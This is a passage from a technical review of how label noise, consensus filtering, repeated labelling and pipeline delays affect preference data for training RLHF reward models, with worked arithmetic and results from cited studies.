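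Galatolo and Beloucif also report that models trained on probe labels can compete with models trained on 50,000 original labels, mainly when both are trained with IPO, a relative of DPO. This is weak evidence for the probe, because on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels lost to those trained on random labels at all five model sizes. Something other than label quality must have decided those comparisons. None of these experiments involved training a separate reward model.

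### Requiring several models to agree

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, use no human labels. Their method, DMAPO, takes 54,236 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model score each answer from 1 to 10. One copy rates helpfulness, another factual accuracy and the third concision. A fourth copy looks for flaws and can subtract up to 0.15 points. An answer counts as desirable if all three scores are at least 7 and as undesirable if all three are at most 4. In both cases, the variance of the scores must also be below 2.5.

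Only 1,871 answers (3.45%) passed. Yao and colleagues then trained the Mistral model on them with a method that needs single answers marked good or bad rather than pairs of answers. The table shows the model's scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4o marks out of 10.

| Training data | Answers | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 7.41 |
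| All answers, no gate | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| Random answers | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Three evaluators, no search for flaws | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Full method | 1,871 | 7.50 |

Only the full method beat the original model, by just 0.09 points. The improvement was clearer on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.3%. Performance on mathematics got worse, perhaps because the concision score penalised long derivations. With a Llama model in place of Mistral, the method scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, slightly below the original model's 7.85.

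Two details make it hard to tell what produced the gain. The search for flaws reduced the dataset by only 172 answers, yet it seems to have raised the score by 0.26 points, more than the rest of the gate did. The variance rule, as published, should also exclude almost no answers that pass the score thresholds, because three scores between 7 and 10 have a variance of at most 2, or 3 with the sample formula. But Yao and colleagues report that 4,297 answers passed when they removed the rule, more than twice as many as with it, so the rule they ran probably differs from the one they describe.

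The choice of evaluator mattered less. When Yao and colleagues replaced Qwen with a Llama model or GPT-4o mini, 71% to 75% of the selection stayed the same and MT-Bench scores fell by no more than 0.05. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one model's quirks, though all these models could share the same mistakes. Yao and colleagues warn that consensus does not guarantee correctness.

### Mistakes that models share

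Agreement among models is useful only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs and a filter keeps the pairs on which all three agree. If their mistakes are independent, only 1.5% of the labels it keeps are wrong. If half of each judge's mistakes come from a shared bias, so that all three are wrong on the same 10% of pairs, and their other mistakes are independent, about 14% of the labels it keeps are wrong. Adding more judges with the same bias would barely help.

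Stage 2 of the Skywork pipeline is open to this objection, because its reward models learned partly from language models and then approved labels that other automatic methods had produced. In reply, the team had people judge random samples of the pairs that the filter kept and of those whose labels it reversed. They compared several filters:

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
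|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best Stage 1 model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best Stage 1 model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

People agreed with the filter on 92% of the labels it overturned. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the filter only confirms what earlier models preferred. Combining two older reward models did not help, but a reward model trained on human-verified pairs made a large difference.

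If these figures hold for the whole pool, with 65% of pairs kept, people would have agreed with only about 59% of the original labels. That would help explain why training on 12 million unchecked pairs improved the reward model so little. People would still disagree with the labels on 14% of the kept pairs, or about 3.6 million.

The check is less likely to catch mistakes that came from the gold labels. Language models drafted the guidelines that annotators followed, and annotators could consult language models before deciding. If the leading models shared a mistake that annotators did not notice, the gold reward model would learn it. People who judged the samples with the same guidelines and tools might then approve it. The paper does not report the sample sizes or whether the judges were independent of the original annotators.

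*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was also one of the automatic judges that overrated answers with stored personal facts. In 291 comparisons between an answer with the facts and one without, users preferred the answer with the facts 45% of the time. The reward model preferred it 81% of the time when given the facts and 20% of the time when not. Given the facts, it predicted users' choices only 52.9% of the time, less than the 55.0% it would have scored by always picking the answer without them. Training on human-verified labels had made the model much better on ordinary benchmarks, but it had not learned when people want a personal answer.

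Galatolo and Beloucif found a similar limit in language models that judge answers directly. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model matched 89.9% of the GPT-4 labels in Nectar and 71.2% of those in UltraFeedback, but only 47.2% of the human labels in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's noisier labels must explain some of the difference, but noise alone would not reduce a good judge's agreement below 50%.

They also examined PRISM, a dataset with raters from 75 countries, grouping its conversations by the raters' location and age. Before preference training, the models' average activations for chosen and rejected answers clearly differed. In the standard versions, after preference training, the difference was much smaller or absent. On the usual preference datasets, the same training increased the difference. The evidence comes mostly from small models, but it suggests that preference training can make a model a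 worse judge for people whose tastes differ from those in its training data. A gate made of several such models could pass labels that these people would reject, and checking whether the models agree would not reveal the problem.

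## The cost of wrong labels against the cost of fewer pairs

A developer with a budget for 30,000 human judgements can label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. The larger dataset will have more wrong labels. One useful way to compare the two is to estimate, for each, how many perfectly labelled pairs would train a reward model equally well.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose a reward model has to learn whether people like answers that cite sources. With perfect labels, the answer with sources wins 60% of the time, 10 points above an even split. If each label has a 16% chance of being wrong, that answer wins only 56.8% of the time (0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16), or 6.8 points above. In general, a flip rate of *e* shrinks the effect by a factor of 1 − 2e. Random variation stays about the same, and it falls only with the square root of the number of pairs. Making the weaker effect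 equally clear therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, so compared with a perfect label, a noisy one carries about this much information:

information = (1 − 2e)²

Developers rarely know the flip rate, but they can measure how often annotators agree. If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *a* is

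a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

If annotators agree at rate *a*, the information in a label is 2*a* − 1, which is also Cohen's kappa when chance agreement is 50%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 73% for answers to general instructions, which gives 0.46. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness data, which gives 0.26. This 10-point drop in agreement removes over 40% of the information, so matching 10,000 labels at 73% agreement would take about 17,700 at 63%.

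The Anthropic labels may be worth even less. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the 63% as agreement between researchers and annotators. If the researchers were always right, the annotators were right 63% of the time and each label is worth only 0.07. Wu also had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, and they matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, each label is worth 0.12.

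Measuring agreement takes more pairs than many projects use. In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, two authors judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks and agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. The 95% confidence interval for summaries runs from about 46% to 74%, so such a label could be worth anywhere from nothing to nearly half as much as a perfect one. Estimating an agreement rate of 73% to within 3 percentage points takes about 840 pairs.

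The formula is most accurate for weak effects and overestimates the remaining information for strong ones. If perfect labels favoured the answer with sources 90% of the time, a 16% flip rate would leave about 24% of the information, not the 46% the formula gives, because the rare exceptions would be hard to distinguish from mistakes.

### Three votes or three pairs

A majority of three is right if all three annotators are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability *q*, the majority is right with probability

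q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

At 73% agreement between annotators, a single label is right 84% of the time and a majority of three is right 93% of the time. The majority label carries 74% as much information as a perfect label and 1.6 times as much as a single label, but it costs three times as much as a single label. Under these assumptions, the information gain over a single label is always a factor of (2 − a)², where a is the agreement rate. Since a is at least 0.5, the gain can never exceed 2.25. If new pairs cost nothing to prepare, it is therefore always better to label three pairs once each than to label one pair three times.

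Preparing a pair does cost something, however. Let *c* be the cost of preparing a pair, measured in labels, and let *R* be the information gain from a majority vote. Labelling a pair once costs c + 1 and labelling it three times costs c + 3. Three labels give more information for the money when

R / (c + 3) > 1 / (c + 1), or c > (3 − R) / (R − 1)

With R = 1.61, the preparation cost has to exceed the cost of about 2.3 labels. The threshold is lower if the developer asks two people first and a third only when they disagree. This gives the same majority label but, at 73% agreement, takes an average of 2.27 labels instead of 3.

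| Agreement rate | One label is right | Majority of three is right | Information gain | Break-even preparation cost, always three labels | Break-even preparation cost, third label only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 85% | 1.88 | 1.3 labels | 0.6 labels |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 1.61 | 2.3 labels | 1.1 labels |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 1.44 | 3.5 labels | 1.7 labels |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 1.21 | 8.5 labels | 4.2 labels |

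When a language model writes both answers to an existing prompt, preparing the pair usually costs far less than a human judgement, which favours labelling more pairs once each over labelling fewer pairs several times. Preparation costs more if people have to chat with a model before each choice, as they did for HH-RLHF, or if experts write the prompts. A repeat label costs as much as the first, since every additional annotator has to read the whole pair.

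### When discarding labelled pairs pays

If a post-label filter discards a share *d* of the pairs, each remaining label must be 1 / (1 − *d*) times as informative to make up for the loss. The table shows how low the flip rate among the remaining labels has to be for this.

| Share of pairs discarded | Starting from 73% agreement (flip rate 16.1%) | Starting from 63% agreement (flip rate 24.5%) |
|---|---|---|
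| 10% | below 14.3% | below 23.1% |
| 30% | below 9.5% | below 19.5% |
| 50% | below 2.0% | below 13.9% |
| 60% | impossible | below 9.7% |

In all these cases, filtering helps only if at least roughly a third of the discarded labels are wrong. Labels with a 25% flip rate are worse than average, but removing them still loses information. Giving doubtful pairs less weight avoids this loss, because any label that is right more than half the time carries some information.

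The same calculation applies to Hu and colleagues' pipeline, where human review cut 54,000 pairs to 30,000. If 75% of GPT-4's original labels were right, at least 84% of the reviewed labels had to be right for the smaller dataset to carry more information.

How well a filter works also depends on where the mistakes occur. An agreement rate of 73% could mean that every label has a 16% chance of being wrong, or that people always judge 46% of the pairs correctly and guess on the other 54%. The table compares the information per original pair in the two cases.

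| | Mistakes spread evenly | Guesses on 54% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One label is right | 84% | 73% |
| Majority of three is right | 93% | 73% |
| Information, one label per pair | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Information, majority of three, all pairs kept | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Information, three labels, unanimous pairs only | 0.58 | 0.36 |

If mistakes are spread evenly across pairs, dropping split votes wastes information, because a two-to-one majority is still right 84% of the time. If people are guessing on the hard pairs, extra votes don't improve those labels, but they do help identify the pairs. Dropping split votes then raises the information from 0.21 to 0.36. Three labels per pair can't show which case applies, because 59.5% of the pairs would be unanimous in both. A fourth label on a sample of pairs would start to distinguish the two cases.

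Even in the second case, the filter doesn't beat single labels if preparing pairs is free. One label on each of three pairs carries 0.63 in total, compared with 0.36 for three labels on one pair followed by the filter.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* suggests reducing labeling mistakes without extra labels by having people compare answers to different prompts. These answers differ more in quality on average, so people should rank them more reliably. However, a reward model mostly has to rank answers to the same prompt, and people may disagree in new ways when deciding whether a good poem is better than a mediocre tax explanation.

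### Earlier research on repeated labelling

Researchers studied this trade-off long before RLHF, mostly with simulated annotators. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) trained decision trees on 12 datasets with annotators who were right 60% of the time. When preparing an item cost as much as three labels, five labels per item gave better results than one for the same total cost on 11 of the 12 datasets. The information formula predicts this, because the majority vote of five labels carries 3.3 times as much information as a single label, while an item with five labels costs only twice as much as an item with one.

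But Sheng and colleagues also found cases that the formula rules out. When new items were free and annotators were right 60% of the time, relabelling 100 mushroom descriptions improved the decision tree more than labelling new ones did. The formula assumes that a model averages over mistakes, but a decision tree can memorise them.

*To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) explains the difference using the example of a model that has to learn that people over 65 are senior citizens. If the model can only choose one cut-off age, a few wrong labels barely change its choice, and more examples help it find the right age. If it can draw any number of boundaries, it may create a separate group for each wrong label. The paper also uses a theoretical limit on the number of examples needed, which contains the same factor of (1 − 2e)².

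Lin and colleagues also found that relabelling helps most when the budget is small. In one simulation with decision trees and annotators who were right 75% of the time, relabelling did better until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. When annotators were right 55% of the time, single labels did better from about 4,000. On 12 real datasets with simulated 55% accuracy, relabelling did better on five, all of which had at least 100 features per item. A reward model has enough parameters to memorise mistakes but is usually trained on each pair only once, so it isn't obvious which of these models it resembles.

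Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, get more out of single labels by training a model, estimating each annotator's reliability from how often the annotator disagrees with the model, and retraining with the labels weighted accordingly. For two-way choices where the items themselves cost nothing, their theory favours labelling each item once if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. Annotators who agree with each other 73% of the time just pass this threshold, while those who agree 63% of the time don't. The threshold comes from comparing upper bounds on the error, so single labels could still be better below it.

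Khetan and colleagues used 1.2 million simulated labels on ImageNet, a large image collection. They tried between one and nine labels per image, and one label gave the lowest error. Single labels also did best with 35,000 real annotations from MS-COCO, another image dataset, and on a third image dataset even when about four in five annotators guessed at random. But that third dataset had ten possible labels, so wrong guesses were spread over nine options, whereas a preference pair has only one wrong answer, which receives all the mistakes.

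The method also needs many labels from each annotator. The simulated ImageNet annotators labelled about 1,200 images each, while HelpSteer3-Preference has about 19 judgements per person, so the method would not suit a crowd like that.

Relabeling improves accuracy more when the developer chooses the items carefully. Sheng and colleagues started with three labels per item and compared ways of assigning more. Average accuracy was 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly, and 79.5% when they chose items on which both the existing labels and a trained model were uncertain. Choosing the items with the most mixed labels worked badly in the long run. If annotators are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 looks mixed even though the majority is almost certainly right, while an item whose first three labels are all wrong is never relabeled.

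Training on a few heavily labelled items can also help a model predict how much people disagree. In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) replaced 5,000 singly labelled items with 500 items that had ten labels each, for a task where people decide whether one sentence follows from another. On one test set, accuracy on majority labels from 100 annotators rose from 60.4% to 69.1%, and the model's predictions matched the spread of human opinions much better. But the heavily labelled items came from the same collection as the test items, which probably explains part of the gain. Accuracy on the older labels for the same test items fell from 67.0% to 64.6%.

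### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels directly by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of the training pairs. Shen and colleagues did this for four datasets and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Shen and colleagues conclude that the datasets are extremely robust to noise.

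A reward model that keeps 90% of its accuracy loses more than 10% of its advantage over guessing, because guessing already gives 50%. A fall from 70% to 63%, for example, removes 35% of that advantage. Wrong test labels also make the measured loss smaller than the real one, just as they shrink a measured gain.

The results still show that reward models can learn from very noisy labels. Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 50% but rarely reversed them. The Bradley-Terry loss leads to this behaviour. If 30% of labels are flipped, an answer favoured by 90% of the original labels is still favoured by 66%, so it should still get the higher score.

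The experiment also provides a rough test of the information formula. Swapping 30% of the labels should leave 16% of the information. Reward models trained on 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF reached more than 95% of their full accuracy, so the swaps should have reduced accuracy by only about 5%. But the models trained with swapped labels kept between 79% and 93% of their accuracy on that dataset. The swaps did more harm than the formula predicts, perhaps because it underestimates their effect on clear pairs.

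*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after replacing some labels with random ones. The RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% random labels, to 75.7% with 50% and to 53.2% with 100%. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels flips only about 25% of them. Without this conversion, comparing these figures with experiments that flip labels directly would make reward models look about twice as tolerant of wrong labels as they are.

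Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect the language model itself. They treated a larger reward model's labels as correct, flipped some of them at various rates, and used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters on the result. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at a flip rate of 45%, but made it worse at 50%.

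The information formula explains why the damage accelerates:

| Flip rate | Information left | Noisy labels needed to replace one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 |

Performance usually rises by a roughly constant amount each time the data double. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling for a dataset of summaries. At that rate, going from perfect labels to a flip rate of 30% would lower accuracy by about 3 points, because it halves the information 2.6 times. Going from 30% to 45% halves it another four times and would lower accuracy by more than 4 points. A study that stops at 30% can therefore make reward models look tolerant of wrong labels, while one that continues to 45% shows large losses. A project with far more pairs than it needs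 can also lose most of the information with little effect.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports this view. The study drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. Performance followed the same general trend as with noiseless labels, but with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory also predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend appears.

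Other apparent conflicts arise because researchers measure different things. Wu trained two small reward models on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% swapped labels for one model and at 33% for the other. Wu treats this as a loss of half the reward signal, which is not visible in the accuracy figures.

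A smaller gap between scores does not necessarily make a reward model worse. With a 25% flip rate, the Bradley-Terry loss halves small gaps even if the model learns perfectly, because the labels are less predictable. If all the gaps halve, the answers stay in the same order and best-of-N picks the same one. The weight on the score in reinforcement learning would need adjusting, but that is easier than collecting new data.

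Wu's best-of-N test is stronger evidence of harm. The reward models chose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a model trained on the original labels graded the chosen answers. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and it disappeared when that share reached 50%. The scores that the reward models trained on swapped labels gave their own choices still rose with N, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no problem. The original HH-RLHF labels are also noisy, so the test measures departure from the grader's preferences rather than from what people want.

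Gao and colleagues also tested filtering without replacing the discarded pairs. They kept only pairs whose score gap would make a Bradley-Terry model at least 80% confident about which answer was better. This removed more than half of the data but improved the results when the wrong labels were concentrated on close pairs. It didn't help when they were spread evenly, because the remaining pairs had the same flip rate as before. A 99% threshold discarded so much data that the results got worse under every type of noise. They measured the gaps with the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so a developer with a less accurate model should expect a smaller benefit.

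Wu swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs, choosing either those with the smallest score gaps or those with the largest. Swapping labels on close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller reward model reversed its order on 40% of the test pairs. Swapping labels on clear pairs led it to reverse only 23%. This is surprising because the training loss makes its largest corrections when a label contradicts a confident score. The experiment is worth repeating with larger models before assuming that mistakes on close pairs are the most harmful.

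### Errors that more data can't remove

The arithmetic so far assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they all share a mistake, such as preferring a longer answer that is wrong, neither extra votes nor extra pairs will correct it. Suppose all annotators make this mistake on 10% of pairs and err independently on 16% of the rest.

| Labels per pair | Wrong majority labels, independent mistakes only | Wrong majority labels, with a shared mistake on 10% of pairs |
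|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 7% | 16% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

The shared mistake also raises the agreement rate, from 73% to about 76%. The formula would then give 86% as the accuracy of a single label, although the true accuracy is about 76%.

As with model judges, filtering for agreement does not remove mistakes that annotators share. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three annotators agree, the pairs affected by shared mistakes rise from 10% of the dataset to 16%.

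*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses simulations that give each feature of an answer a weight and measure the angle between the true and learned weights. This angle helps show how independent mistakes differ from a bias toward length. Suppose people truly care only about correctness, with a weight of 1. Independent mistakes might reduce the learned weight to about 0.7, but the weights still point in the same direction, so the ranking stays correct given enough pairs. If annotators also give length a weight of 0.5, the direction turns by 27 degrees, and more labels from the same people only make the reward model learn the wrong direction more precisely.

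Changing the training loss can correct for independent mistakes, but only in part. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss for DPO, which works the same way for reward models:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

Reversing a label adds exactly the score gap to the loss, so this simplifies to

corrected loss = loss(label as given) − e / (1 − 2e) × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))

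With a flip rate of 16%, the correction lowers the loss by 0.24 for each point of score gap, which offsets the shrinking of score gaps that wrong labels cause but doesn't recover the lost information. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), random flips at rate e multiply the guaranteed curvature of the loss by 1 − 2e, so the data determine the best scores less precisely. The correction also becomes unstable as the flip rate approaches 50%, because its denominator, 1 − 2e, approaches zero.

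The *Guide* suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. If annotators made mistakes independently at those rates, they would agree on 68% to 90% of pairs, but agreement in HH-RLHF is 63%, below that range. A developer who assumed too low a flip rate would correct too little for wrong labels.

A single flip rate also can't describe labeling mistakes that depend on the answers being compared. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as length. In tests with planted mistakes that depended on such features, the estimates came close to the true probabilities. Standard DPO lost performance quickly as the flip rate rose, methods that assume a single rate did moderately well, and the new method did best. But the researchers knew which preferences were mistakes because they had planted them. With real labels,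 a method that treats a preference for longer answers as an error will also remove it where users want more detail.

Independent labeling mistakes can even make a reward model rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped at random. With half swapped, the labels contained no information, yet the model still tended to rank answers by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The labels can't have caused this tendency, which was probably there from the start or arose during training. Better labels would normally have outweighed it.

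Asking annotators to explain their choices, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, may not catch many errors. In Wu's study, participants chose an answer and then had to justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. A written reason is therefore weak evidence that the annotator had a firm preference.

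To find mistakes that annotators share, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the same annotators' habits. Experts could verify the facts in a few hundred pairs, including some on which the annotators were unanimous. To test for a bias toward longer answers, the developer could have people compare equally correct answers, one of which is longer only because it repeats itself. A few hundred such pairs are enough to show whether the longer answer wins much more than half the time. If it does, collecting 100,000 more ordinary labels would not remove the bias.

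## Why staged pipelines deliver data slowly

The only limitation Hu and colleagues discuss is that their pipeline may not produce enough data in a short time. They therefore recommend the pipeline for the later stages of reward-model training and for narrow domains, and suggest relying on AI-labelled or open data at first. They don't report how long any stage took, but a few assumptions are enough for an estimate.

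### Reviews needed for each usable pair

Suppose annotators review *r* pairs a week and a share *y* of the reviewed pairs survives. Collecting *N* usable pairs then takes

weeks of review = N / (r × y)

At 10,000 reviews a week, a single pass that keeps every pair reaches 30,000 pairs in three weeks. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 54,000 reviews produced about 30,000 pairs, so *y*, the number of pairs kept per review, was about 0.56. The same annotators would need 5.4 weeks to complete those reviews.

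If three checks after the review each pass 80% of the pairs, only 51% remain, so the review takes nearly twice as long to produce the same number of final pairs. Collecting several judgements per pair lengthens the review further. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data had roughly 3.4 judgements per pair and a yield of roughly 70%. With those figures, producing 30,000 final pairs would take over 14 weeks at 10,000 judgements a week.

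Careful work also lowers *r*. At about 2,500 reviews a week, roughly the rate of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators, 54,000 would take more than 21 weeks.

A post-label filter always lengthens the human stage, because people have already reviewed the pairs that it drops. A pre-label filter can shorten it. If the filter passes a share *p* of all pairs and a share *s* of the usable ones, the review time changes by a factor of p/s. GPT-4's filter in Hu and colleagues' pipeline passed about 40% of the pairs, so the time it saved depends on how many usable pairs were among them:

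| Share of usable pairs that the filter passed | Weeks of review without the filter | Weeks of review with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 5.4 |

In the last row, the filter lengthens the human stage because it removes usable pairs more often than others.

### Delays between stages

The formula covers only the review. The next table adds assumed times for the other steps. Each step starts when the previous one has finished with the whole dataset.

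| Step | Single pass | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting prompts (and filtering them, if staged) | 0.5 weeks | 1 week |
| Generating answers | 0.5 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Filtering pairs with a model | – | 0.5 weeks |
| Human review | 3 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| Checking labels and dropping pairs | – | 1 week |
| Total | 4 weeks | 8.4 weeks |

Discarded pairs account for 2.4 of the 4.4 extra weeks, and the additional steps account for the other two. Hiring twice as many annotators would cut the staged pipeline's total only to 5.7 weeks, because the steps other than annotation would take as long as before.

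An iterative pipeline repeats these delays in every round. The Skywork team used a reward model trained on earlier labels to choose the next pairs, so it could not finish preparing a round until the previous one was complete. If retraining and selection take a week per round, eight rounds add eight weeks, even if each round contains few pairs. Skywork's eight rounds would have averaged nearly five weeks each if they filled the roughly nine months of annotation.

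Slow rounds also make a pipeline hard to improve. Testing another version of the Skywork pipeline with its own human labels would have required nine more months or a second team of annotators. This helps explain why the researchers tested most components only in the first round.

### Early batches and vendor contracts

Some of the delay comes before labeling starts. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert writes that data vendors are short of capacity and new customers may struggle to get data quickly. Buyers have to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead, and they can't easily postpone it because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months in advance.

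Lambert gives the example of a six-week contract worth about $500,000, with weekly batches that grow over time. The buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, which are used for calibration. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model. A team new to the process may miss that target and spend the last weeks collecting labels on answers from a model it doesn't trust. This is one practitioner's account, and Lambert notes that larger contracts can look very different.

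The following invented schedule shows what calibration does to the supply of usable pairs:

| Week | Pairs reviewed | Share kept | Usable pairs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 40% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 50% | 7,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 60% | 14,200 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 65% | 22,000 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 65% | 29,800 |

Halfway through the contract, the developer has less than a quarter of the usable pairs.

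Single-pass labelling also needs calibration, because its annotators have to learn the instructions, but a staged pipeline has more rules to get right, and mistakes in the early rules take longer to correct. If the developer changes how many annotators must agree, the new rule can apply to existing labels the same day, whereas fixing a prompt filter that is too strict means putting new prompts through every later stage.

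### Why older pairs are worth less

Developers keep training the language model while its answers are in the pipeline, so the pairs gradually stop being on-policy. In the schedule above, the answers are about seven weeks old when the staged dataset is ready, compared with three weeks for the single pass.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no reward model matches human preferences perfectly, so training makes it most accurate on answers like those in its data. Suppose the old model wrote very short answers, and people usually preferred the longer of two because it was more complete. A reward model could do well by favouring length. Once the language model writes long answers, extra length may be padding, and the same rule fails. Even an unlimited number of pairs from the old model would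 not solve this.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches while building its chat models. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's responses, because reward-model accuracy can fall quickly without them.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a later Meta project, a set of AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Whenever a new batch of preference pairs arrived, the team retrained its reward model on all the pairs collected so far. The table shows each version's accuracy on pairs from four batches in 2024, where guessing would score 50%.

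| Last batch in the training data | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing when tested on a batch less than four weeks newer than its own. Its accuracy on pairs from live chats between annotators and characters fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than chance.

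Ageing is probably not the whole explanation. The September reward model did about equally well on the October and December batches, but it should have done worse on the December batch if the language model had drifted steadily away from the September data. Pairs from the same batch may share topics or annotators' habits, which would help a reward model only on its own batch. To separate these effects, the same annotators could judge answers from the old and new language models to the same prompts in the same week.

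Including the older pairs did not hurt the reward model. The December model, trained on all four batches, was slightly more accurate on the September pairs than the September model had been. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping their annotation guidelines largely unchanged.

Other studies found larger problems when training a language model directly on preference pairs. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points from DPO on pairs written by a smaller model from another family, and often gained nothing. Pairs made from its own answers worked much better. Last month's version of a model probably writes answers closer to the current version's than a different model does, so this result may overstate the harm from a delay.

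*StalePO* (2026) describes the same problem in machine translation, where companies can't afford new human edits every time they replace the model. The old edited translations are typically worse than the new model's output in most respects and better in only a few. This is a serious problem for methods that train the model to imitate the chosen answer, but it should matter less for a reward model, because a correct ranking of two old answers stays correct even if the current model would write neither.

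A pre-label filter also selects pairs early in the pipeline, so its choices have time to become outdated before the labels arrive. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranked 4,134 pairs by how useful they were to a model at three points in its training, and the correlation between the early and late rankings was below 0.5. A pair that the filter selected as useful may therefore be of little use to the model by the time people have labelled it.

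Changing the base model can bring back the problem of mismatched model families. Malik and colleagues also got worse results when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Lambert cites their work as evidence for using on-policy pairs, but they did not test pairs of different ages. They recommend reusing a good reward model's training recipe rather than the finished model. A developer who switches base models can do this by training a new reward model on the existing pairs, without waiting for new labels.

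### Online and batched collection

Online collection produces the freshest pairs because people label the current model's answers during training. Offline collection uses a fixed dataset. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes a compromise, batched collection, in which developers gather a large set of answers, train on them for longer, and then repeat the process with the updated model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built an online system to collect labels from Scale AI annotators. It kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for them, paused reinforcement learning when labels fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times. The schedule required 75% of the labels collected after the initial set to arrive by halfway through training.

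With 60,000 labels each, the online version's summaries beat the offline version's on 64% of Reddit posts (71% in the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. The two versions performed about equally well on two simpler tasks, writing in a cheerful or a descriptive style.

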